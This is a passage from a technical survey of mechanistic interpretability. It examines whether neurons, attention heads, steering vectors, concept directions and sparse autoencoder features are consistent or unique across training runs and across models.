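Instead of matching neurons after training, we could design the network so that each feature ends up in the same neuron every time. Bürgin and colleagues call this *neuron identifiability* and study layers with the weights

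$$W_{\text{eff}}=F+D\odot W.$$

Training adjusts only $W$. The matrix $F$ contains fixed random numbers, and $D$ scales each trainable weight, often by 0 or 1. Every run uses the same $F$ and $D$, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable.

Not every such asymmetry is enough. When Bürgin and colleagues set $F$ to zero and used $D$ only to delete some of each neuron's connections, separately trained networks still had to be reordered before their weights could be mixed, because real inputs are correlated. A neuron with no connection to one pixel can often get the same information from neighbouring pixels, so different neurons can still replace one another on the data the network actually receives.

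Large fixed weights work better because they make some neurons need much smaller trainable weights than others to learn the same feature. Suppose one neuron has fixed weights (5, 0), another has (0, 5), and a feature requires total weights of (5, 1). The first neuron needs trainable weights of (0, 1), with length 1, while the second needs (5, −4), with length 6.4. Training tends to keep weights small, especially with weight decay, so the first neuron should usually learn the feature. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once the fixed weights were large enough, matching neurons across runs by their number worked almost as well as the best possible matching.

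The method is less effective when the inputs vary in only a few dimensions, because many neurons' fixed weights then have similar effects on the data. In a test with 64 neurons per layer, accuracy halfway between two networks was 46.4 percentage points lower than for the two networks themselves on two-dimensional data, but only 6.1 points lower on 32-dimensional data.

Fixed identities also have a drawback. If the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, the neurons stay close to their random starting point. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such networks cannot approximate some functions well. Knowing where a feature will be also doesn't make it easier to interpret. Like an ordering constraint in a mixture model, $F$ helps determine which neuron carries a feature, but that neuron may still respond to several unrelated things.

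### How stable attention heads are

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 GPT-like networks for *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, the largest study of heads across seeds. Most were small models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, trained with Adam or AdamW. The team trained each of these 24 combinations 50 times, and GPT-2 small 5 times with each algorithm.

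To compare two heads, they ran both networks on the same 100 prompts and computed the cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns. This choice avoids the problem of arbitrary coordinates inside a head, which don't affect its attention pattern. The stability of head $i$ in run $m$ is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),A_j^{n}(p)\big),$$

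where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, $\mathcal P$ is the set of prompts and $N$ is the number of runs. In words, they average the similarity over prompts, pick the most similar head in the same layer of another run, and average these best scores over all the other runs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 and then rose again. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Some middle-layer heads best matched a head in a neighbouring layer of the other network, but allowing such matches raised the scores only slightly, so shifts between layers explain little of the drop.

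AdamW is a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Using AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, with nearly no change in prediction quality. Attention patterns don't depend on a head's internal coordinates, so weight decay must have done more than select among equivalent coordinates.

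Bali and colleagues suspect that growing weights cause instability, partly because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with more than two layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. However, the size of the query weights can change without affecting attention if the key weights change to compensate, so the size of the product of the query and key weights would be a better test.

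They also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more. If this holds up, the heads that researchers most want to explain in a single network may be the least likely to reappear in another training run. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy. With only eight heads in a layer, even unrelated quantities would typically have a correlation of around 0.4, positive or negative.

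Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more consistent across training runs than the attention heads at every depth. They measured the residual stream with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which scores how closely the pattern of similarities between a network's activations on different inputs matches the pattern in another network. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect this score. The result is plausible, since the outputs of different heads can add up to much the same total, but a CKA of 0.9 doesn't indicate the same amount of agreement as a head score of 0.9. Both networks also receive the same text, which could make their residual streams look somewhat alike even without training.

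### What the head score leaves out

The head score has no null baseline, and best-match scores rise with the number of candidates even if the heads are unrelated. If similarities between unrelated heads were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of 8 would average 0.89 and the best of 16 would average 0.94. Real similarities won't follow this distribution, but their best-match scores will still rise with more candidates, so comparisons between models with 8 and 16 heads per layer need a correction. The score also uses nearest-neighbour matching, which allows several heads to share one partner.

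Short prompts raise the score too. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token always gives itself all its attention and the next few have little choice. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens and another that always attends to the previous token. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n}},$$

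which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although the heads behave very differently. Bali and colleagues indeed found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. The formula suggests that some of the fall is purely arithmetical. Their main prompts had 15 to 80 tokens, for which these two heads would score between 0.47 and 0.25.

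Early heads may match well across runs because they are generic. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within the same network and found that early and late heads resembled one another, while middle heads were more distinct. Stability across runs follows the same pattern. If all eight heads in a layer have nearly the same attention pattern, each will closely match a head in another run, but it would match the other seven about as well. A middle-layer head with a score of 0.70 and no close rival could be better evidence of a recurring role than an early head with a score of 1.0. Reporting the gap between the best and second-best match scores would help distinguish these cases.

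Finally, an attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it writes. Two heads that both attend to the previous token get a perfect score, even if one copies that token's identity and the other records only whether it was a comma. Gurnee and colleagues also note that heads often put all their attention on the first token, and that in GPT-2 medium this usually makes a head's output very small. Two heads that are inactive in this way on every test prompt will match almost perfectly, whatever they do when they are active. A stronger test would also compare the heads' outputs or the effects of removing them.

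Another approach is to start with a role and look for heads that perform it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine seeds each. This doesn't require matching heads between models, because the score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the previous token. Such heads appeared in every size at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more, both between seeds and between sizes. Trott treats function, timing and position as separate ways a finding can carry over to another model, and here the evidence is clearly stronger for timing than for position. He also cautions that attending to the previous token is necessary for this role but doesn't prove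 that the head performs it.

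## Concept directions within one model and between models

Few neurons recur across training runs, but a concept doesn't need its own neuron, so researchers often look for a direction in the residual stream instead. They can use the direction as a probe or as a *steering vector*, which they add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A direction from one model may work in another after a change of coordinates, even if many other directions work equally well in the first model. Successful transfer is therefore not evidence that the direction is unique.

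### When two models give the same output

For the last layer of a language model, there is an exact result. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models give the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer vectors into the other's, provided that the token vectors are varied enough. A model of this kind converts a text $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ coordinates and has a vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$:

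$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

Dividing the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ removes the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x).$$

A second model, with functions $\tilde f$ and $\tilde g$ but the same probabilities, must have the same log ratios. Therefore

$$(\tilde g(a)-\tilde g(b))\cdot \tilde f(x)=(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x).$$

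Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. Take $M$ pairs, and put the first model's differences $g(a)-g(b)$ into the columns of a matrix $L$ and the second model's into $\tilde L$. The equations become $\tilde L^\top\tilde f(x)=L^\top f(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$\tilde f(x)=Af(x),\qquad A=\tilde L^{-\top}L^\top.$$

Since $A$ doesn't depend on $x$, the same map works for every text. In effect, the $M$ log ratios are a set of coordinates that both models have to share.

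The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the *diversity condition*. It can hold only if there are at least $M+1$ tokens. GPT-2 small easily exceeds this minimum, with 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens. *All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails. The model has two coordinates and three tokens, with vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of $f(x)$ adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels out of the probabilities. We can therefore apply any nonlinear function to that coordinate without changing the output.

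### What a linear map preserves

If a probe $w$ reads $w\cdot f(x)$ from the first model, the probe $A^{-\top}w$ gets exactly the same reading from the second:

$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Af(x))=w\cdot f(x).$$

So if a linear probe detects sentiment in one model with 90% accuracy, some linear probe detects it in the other with the same accuracy. A steering vector $v$ transforms differently from the probe, to $Av$, but it still shifts the probe's reading by the same amount, $w\cdot v$.

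$A$ can change angles, lengths and individual coordinates. For example, if $A$ triples the first coordinate, the perpendicular steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37° apart. Two probes that start with those same values become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), which are 143° apart. A claim that two concepts have perpendicular directions is therefore not invariant under such maps. The exact weight symmetries of the residual stream only rotate it, so they preserve angles. The theorem allows a larger class of maps because it treats $f$ and $g$ as arbitrary functions.

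Roeder and colleagues tested their prediction on the four published sizes of GPT-2, using about 2,000 sentences. The last layers resembled one another much more closely than three earlier layers did. This agrees with the theory but isn't a strict test of it, because the four models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates, so no invertible map can connect them. In smaller experiments on images, similarity between runs rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. No comparable theorem covers the layers before the last one, where researchers usually look for concept directions.

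### When the outputs only nearly match

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations. They measured how close the outputs were by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log probability, weighted by each token's probability.

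A simple version of their construction has four labels, each with a cluster of inputs on a circle. Going round the circle, the order is cat, dog, ship, truck in the first model and cat, ship, dog, truck in the second. Cat and ship are opposite each other in the first model but at right angles in the second. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so none can turn the first arrangement into the second. Lengthening the token vectors $g(y)$ in both models moves the probability of each input's top label closer to 1. The models agree on the top label, so their outputs converge while the arrangements stay the same. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the similarity of the representations stayed at about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

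This can happen because the derivation above uses log ratios even for very improbable tokens, which hardly affect the KL divergence. If one model assigns "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat and another assigns it one in a billion, the log ratio between "spaceship" and "cat" differs by 6.9, but the divergence rises by less than 0.00001.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobile and ship, and in another it lay between automobile and horse. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their outputs were not nearly identical, with a divergence of about 1.1. Two dimensions also force the clusters into a ring, where their order matters much more than it would in 768 dimensions. The theorem shows what is possible, but these experiments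 don't establish how often it happens in language models.

Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance $\epsilon$ between models' outputs, which takes improbable labels fully into account. They prove that a measure of dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of coordinates in the representation. The dissimilarity reaches 1 for unrelated representations, so the bound is only useful if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.00065 for a model with 768 coordinates. Their CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to apply, even with only two coordinates. In simulations, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations.

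### Similarity scores and what they ignore

Whether two representations count as similar depends on the score used to compare them. Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices of two models' activations on the same inputs, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds linear combinations of the columns of $X$ and of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. Invertible linear maps don't change the result, so CCA suits Roeder's theorem. However, it gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as one that dominates the activations, and Roeder and colleagues note that random noise in low-variance directions can produce spuriously high correlations. If there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the score will usually be 1 even if the models are unrelated.

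*SVCCA* deals with the noise by keeping only the directions of greatest variance in each model before applying CCA. It therefore ignores everything in the directions it drops. Linear CKA, which Bali and colleagues used for the residual stream, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating either model's activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction does not. *Orthogonal Procrustes* finds the rotation (or reflection) $R$ that minimises $\lVert XR-Y\rVert_F$. If the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the answer is $R=UV^\top$. Dividing the sum of the singular values by $\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F$ gives a score between 0 and 1.

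Suppose two models both represent sentiment and formality, and these two concepts are uncorrelated. In the first model, the activations have a standard deviation of 3 along the sentiment direction and 1 along the formality direction. In the second, they have a standard deviation of 1 along the sentiment direction and 3 along the formality direction.

| Score | Changes it ignores | Result in the example |
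|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, keeping one direction | Rotation, overall scale and all dropped directions | 0.00 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale | 0.22 |
| Procrustes score | Rotation and overall scale | 0.60 |

SVCCA gives zero because it keeps sentiment from one model and formality from the other. All of these results are correct, but the scores measure different things. CCA detects that a linear probe can read both concepts equally well from both models, while the other scores respond to which concept dominates each model's activations. Nielsen and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed CKA argue that a score should ignore only rotations, partly because the relative sizes of activations matter for the task. Choosing a score means deciding which changes to the activations are harmless, so a verdict of "similar" or "different" should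 list those changes.

### Many steering vectors for one behaviour

Even within a single model, behaviour may not pick out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, base their argument on directions that the output doesn't register. Let $o(h)$ be the model's scores for all possible next tokens (its *logits*) when the activation at some layer is $h$. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ gives approximately

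$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the logits respond to small changes in $h$. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ works as well, so infinitely many vectors are tied.

They tested this in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, $v$ was the average difference between activations on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They added random unit vectors perpendicular to $v$ and used automatic classifiers to score the trait in the model's answers. The scores with and without the random vector differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. In another test, they compared $v$ with the direction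 in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

However, Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the logits show that these random vectors do affect the output. Adding a random vector as long as $v$ moved Qwen's logits by 85% to 105% as much as $v$ itself did, and Llama's by 54% to 84%. They emphasise that adding the random vector to $v$ moved the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length, but geometry predicts a gap like this. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a vector of length 1 moves it by 1, while replacing it with the perpendicular vector moves it by $\sqrt2$, a ratio of 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73, as we would expect if every direction affected the output about equally.

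Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the unregistered space by counting the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts and treating the rest as having no effect on the output. But a direction can affect the output even if activations don't vary along it on ordinary prompts, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions that vary are the same as the ones that affect the output. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector has to be unregistered on all of them to be truly equivalent.

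The comparison of trait scores is also hard to interpret. If steering hardly changes a trait, any two vectors will look equivalent. The pair with a cosine of −0.54 is suspicious for this reason, since vectors that point in largely opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite ways. In an experiment that varied the type of prompt, a random vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar prompts, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

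Their conclusion still holds if the evidence consists only of trait scores, even without any unregistered directions. Each prompt gives one score, so for small changes to $v$, matching the scores on 100 prompts imposes just 100 conditions. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, which leaves at least 3,996 dimensions in which $v$ can change. Full logits on many prompts provide much more evidence and could leave far fewer candidates, perhaps only one.

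### Carrying directions between models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive test of directions across models. They transferred directions from each of 11 instruction-tuned models to each of the others, for a total of 110 ordered pairs. The models came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and used ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to fit a linear map from the source model's activations to the target's.

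They used two of their directions to read information from the activations. The correctness direction is the average difference between a model's activations on right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. The sentiment direction is the difference between the average activations on 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. To transfer a direction, they mapped the source model's activations for these prompts into the target model and took the difference there. They used labels from the target only to evaluate the result.

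The measure for correctness is *recovery*, the share of the improvement from the target's own direction that the carried direction achieves. Gemma-2-9B, for example, answers 64% of the ARC-Challenge science questions correctly without any direction and 85% with its own. A carried direction that raised this 64% to 80% would have a recovery of 16/21, or 76%. Recovery is negative when the carried direction does worse than no direction. The measure for sentiment is accuracy, and the target's own probe averages 89.5%.

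| Map and direction | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map from ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same plus unlabelled task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Map from school maths problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, first map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
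| Control: random direction in the target | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The controls show that the map can't turn an arbitrary direction into a useful one. The prompts used to fit the map matter a great deal, and it can be hard to tell which ones are relevant. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, but without answers, and the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer.

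Armstrong and colleagues measure whether the map's data cover a direction $\delta$ (written as a row) with the *coverage score*

$$c=\frac{\lVert\delta S\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad S=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X,$$

where $X$ holds the source activations used to fit the map and $\lambda$ is the regression penalty. Along a direction in which the data have a total squared variation of $s$, $S$ multiplies $\delta$ by $s/(s+\lambda)$. Take $\lambda=1$ and data with a variation of 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The direction (0.6, 0.8) shrinks to (0.594, 0.4), so its coverage is 0.72. With no variation at all along the second axis, the map would lose that part of the direction completely.

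If the two models' activations really do correspond linearly, apart from random noise, the expected angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa\ge1$ depends on the pair of models. Adding task prompts raised coverage for ARC from 0.58 to 0.83. Even with $\kappa=1$, a coverage of 0.83 allows an angle of up to 34°, so the bound alone can't explain why recovery was as high as 88%. Across all pairs, maps and repetitions, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. The score mainly tells good maps from bad ones. When Armstrong and colleagues used one kind of map for a third direction, which controls refusal, coverage did not predict which pairs of models would do well.

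Coverage also explains why a map between models can fail even when their activations have much the same overall shape. At middle depth, the models' similarity score (linear CKA) averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 when the prompts were shuffled. A map fitted on one of nine subject areas had an $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that area but −1.94 on the other eight (always predicting the average would score 0). A map fitted on all nine areas scored 0.47. The regression fitted on one area couldn't extrapolate to directions that its data did not contain.

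Carrying a direction from one model to another can also reduce the number of labels needed in the target. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, the carried ARC direction was about as good as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. The best direction they could build from the target's activations without labels recovered −14% on ARC, and on sentiment it was 22 percentage points less accurate than the target's own probe.

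These results are strong evidence that the models contain corresponding information, but all the models received the same text. A map from simple word counts to the target's activations might therefore also carry a sentiment direction fairly well, and the controls don't test this. Word counts are a less likely explanation for the correctness direction. Armstrong and colleagues used these two directions only to read information from activations, so the results don't show that the target model uses them. The refusal direction provides causal evidence. When they added the carried version to a target's activations, the model refused harmless requests about as often as with its own direction (102% recovery when the map included task prompts).

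### Random rotations between seeds

Armstrong and colleagues compared models that differ in size, family and training data. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models that differ only in their seeds. From the third of the six layers onwards, an SAE trained on one model's residual stream reconstructed another model's activations worse, on average, than predicting the mean activation would. After McCann rotated the second model's activations with orthogonal Procrustes, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

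The rotations themselves look random. For any rotation of $d$ coordinates,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and $\mathrm{tr}(R)/d$ is the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version. With 512 coordinates, a random rotation should be about $\sqrt{1024}=32$ from the identity. McCann measured an average of 31.99, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0006. This is a plausible result, because the usual random starting weights favour no direction in the residual stream.

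McCann also reports that the two models' SAE decoder vectors match without rotation. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the models share features up to a random rotation, which would make a feature's vector in one model almost perpendicular to its counterpart in the other. The best match among 4,096 unrelated vectors (eight per coordinate, as in McCann's SAEs) would have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder reconstructs the same activations that its encoder reads, so if the activations rotate, the decoder vectors have to rotate too.

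A more likely explanation is that the SAEs shared a starting seed. Their decoders would then have begun with identical random vectors, and any vectors that moved little during training would still match. Features that never became active might not have moved at all. This is unconfirmed because the paper does not state the seeds. The match is higher than we would expect from independent starts, because Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30% of features in common between SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of the same model. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different seeds would test the explanation. If it is right, the average cosine should fall to about 0.16 before rotation, and the cosine after rotation would show how many features the models share.

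The recovered reconstruction doesn't settle that question either, because good reconstruction after rotation could reflect matching covariances instead of matching features. In a small bracket-matching model that McCann also studied, the SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Feature activations are better evidence. When McCann ran one SAE on both Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activations on the two was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. This suggests that rotation accounts for a substantial part of the difference between seeds, but many individual features still don't correspond closely.

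McCann concludes that steering vectors also need rotating before they are used in a model trained from another seed, because unrotated vectors changed that model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the output of the model they came from. McCann calls this an inverted effect, but KL divergence, the measure used, shows the size of a change and not its direction. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, lists the benefit of rotating steering vectors as a prediction. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal results support the general idea, although their maps can stretch directions as well as rotate them.

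### Portable but not unique

A direction can transfer to another model even if it isn't the only direction that works in the source model. Suppose $v$ steers the source model towards refusal, and adding another vector $n$ to $v$ doesn't change the measured behaviour. A linear map $W$ sends $v$ and $v+n$ to $Wv$ and $Wv+Wn$ in the target model. If adding $Wn$ doesn't change the target's behaviour either, both directions transfer equally well, so successful transfer isn't evidence for one over the other.

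Armstrong and colleagues compute a direction as the difference between two averages, so the same model and prompts always give the same direction. This rule picks one member of the equivalence class. Their results support the claim that a direction chosen this way in one model corresponds to a direction with the same effect in another, but they do not show that either model has only one such direction.

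If adding $Wn$ changes the target model's behaviour, evidence from both models together distinguishes $v$ from $v+n$. But the direction that transfers better need not be the one the source model uses, because the map may be inaccurate along $n$. Finding out which direction the source model uses would require richer measurements of that model, such as its full logits on prompts where $v$ and $v+n$ should have different effects.

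## When a sparse dictionary is unique in theory

The directions in the previous section came mostly from labelled prompts, such as positive and negative film reviews. An SAE has no labels, and it has to find thousands of directions at once from the activations alone. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be activation vectors with $m$ coordinates each. The SAE looks for a dictionary $A$, whose $d$ columns are the feature directions, and a matrix $F$, whose columns are the codes (the strengths of the features on each token), such that

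$$X\approx AF.$$

Usually $d$ is larger than $m$, and each code has at most $k$ nonzero entries. We can always reorder the features, or double a direction and halve its entries in the codes, without changing $X$. The question is whether $X$ determines everything else about the dictionary and codes.

Reconstruction alone doesn't determine the dictionary, so a unique answer requires an assumption about the codes, such as sparsity. Without one, we can replace the dictionary $A$ by $AM$ and the codes $F$ by $M^{-1}F$, for any invertible matrix $M$, without changing the reconstruction, as with the blended autoencoder coordinates described earlier. We could also use the $m$ coordinate axes as the dictionary and the activations themselves as the codes, which would give perfect reconstruction without explaining anything.

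### Independent sources

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that observed signals are linear mixtures of statistically independent sources (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*). Suppose there are two independent sources, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Their possible pairs of values form the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45° moves the corners to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. Requiring independence therefore rules out this rotation.

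The joint distribution of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance is unchanged by rotation, so we cannot recover the original axes from independence alone. ICA therefore allows at most one Gaussian source.

Standard ICA also needs at least as many measured coordinates as sources, whereas an SAE typically has several times more features than coordinates. A language model's features probably don't meet ICA's independence assumption either, since texts about Paris often mention France. The theory of sparse dictionaries requires neither assumption.

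### The spark condition

Sparsity helps because it limits where the activations can lie. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation is on one of $d$ lines through the origin, and the lines can be found with enough data. If two are active at a time, every activation is on a plane spanned by two features, and a feature's direction is the line where its planes meet. For example, the direction for France is where the plane for France and capital cities meets the plane for France and wine.

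This method can fail in three dimensions, because any two different planes through the origin meet in a line even if they share no feature. Some of the lines would therefore not correspond to features. In four or more dimensions, two planes spanned by four linearly independent directions meet only at the origin.

The *spark condition* generalises this requirement. A dictionary satisfies it at sparsity level $k$ if, for any codes $f$ and $f'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

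$$Af=Af'\;\Rightarrow\; f=f'.$$

The difference $f-f'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent. This is possible only if $m\ge 2k$.

Even when feature directions are spread as far apart as possible, an activation may not determine which features are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Three directions can't be farther apart than this, but they add up to zero, so the activation is the same whether all three features are equally active or all are inactive.

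Even if a dictionary satisfies the spark condition, another might explain the same activations. Song and colleagues rule this out with a theorem that Hillar and Sommer published in 2015. For given $k$ and $d$, there is a set of

$$k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

sparse codes, which we can call the witness set, with the following property. Take the activations that a dictionary $A$ produces from these codes. If $A$ and $A'$ both satisfy the spark condition, and $A'$ can also reproduce all these activations exactly with $k$-sparse codes, then the two dictionaries and their codes are the same up to order and scale.

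Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial 8-dimensional activations made from 16 known features, with 3 active at a time. There are 560 ways to choose 3 features out of 16, so the witness set has $3\times560^2=940{,}800$ codes. They used 50,000 samples, about 5% of that number. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations, still learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones after one-to-one matching. The witness set is large enough to guarantee uniqueness in every case, but a particular dictionary may need far less data.

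The theorem's requirement can't be met in practice for a realistic SAE. One that Song and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M had 16,384 features, with 20 active at a time. There are about $8\times10^{65}$ ways to choose 20 features from 16,384, and the witness set would need about $10^{133}$ codes, but the SAE was trained on only 500 million tokens. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between SAEs on real activations as empirical evidence of consistency and don't claim a formal guarantee.

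### The same dictionary with different codes

Researchers often compare only the dictionaries of two SAEs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also compare the codes. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if, for any two versions trained independently on unlimited data, a single renumbering of the features (with sign changes where necessary) makes

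- the dictionaries differ by at most $\epsilon_D$, and
- the codes of almost every activation differ by at most $\epsilon_z$.

Any two SAEs with bounded codes meet this definition if the tolerances are large enough, so meeting it is informative only when the tolerances are small. The definition also doesn't refer to any true features, so two runs could meet it by agreeing on the wrong ones.

Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their construction puts more directions into a subspace than the subspace has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the dictionary might contain (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The activation (3, 3) equals 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, and also 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could therefore reconstruct this activation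 perfectly using entirely different features.

The theorem proves only that such a dictionary exists. The constructed dictionary's directions all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, so it badly violates the spark condition, and a real SAE's dictionary is unlikely to be so extreme. The theorem also doesn't show that training would produce both sets of codes. But it does show that dictionary similarity alone can't establish that an SAE's features are active on the same tokens in every run.

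### Allowing for small errors

The spark condition guarantees unique codes for a known dictionary, but only when the reconstruction is exact. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent, but replacing one with the other moves the activation by only 0.14. If the reconstruction error can be that large, either direction could fit the same activation.

The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) excludes such cases by requiring the dictionary to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes:

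$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Az\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

The inequality has to hold for every code $z$ with up to a given number of nonzero entries. Perpendicular directions of length 1 have $\delta=0$, and the pair above has $\delta=0.99$. The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has up to $2k$ nonzero entries, so to distinguish any two such codes, we need the inequality to hold for up to $2k$ nonzero entries. If it does with $\delta<1$, two $k$-sparse codes a distance $r$ apart produce activations at least $\sqrt{1-\delta}\,r$ apart.

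Checking every set of $2k$ features is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues define an *approximate RIP* that covers only combinations found in the data. For any two activations, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only features active on at least one of them. The condition therefore covers features that are active on different tokens as well as features that are active together, but it ignores the many combinations that never arise this way.

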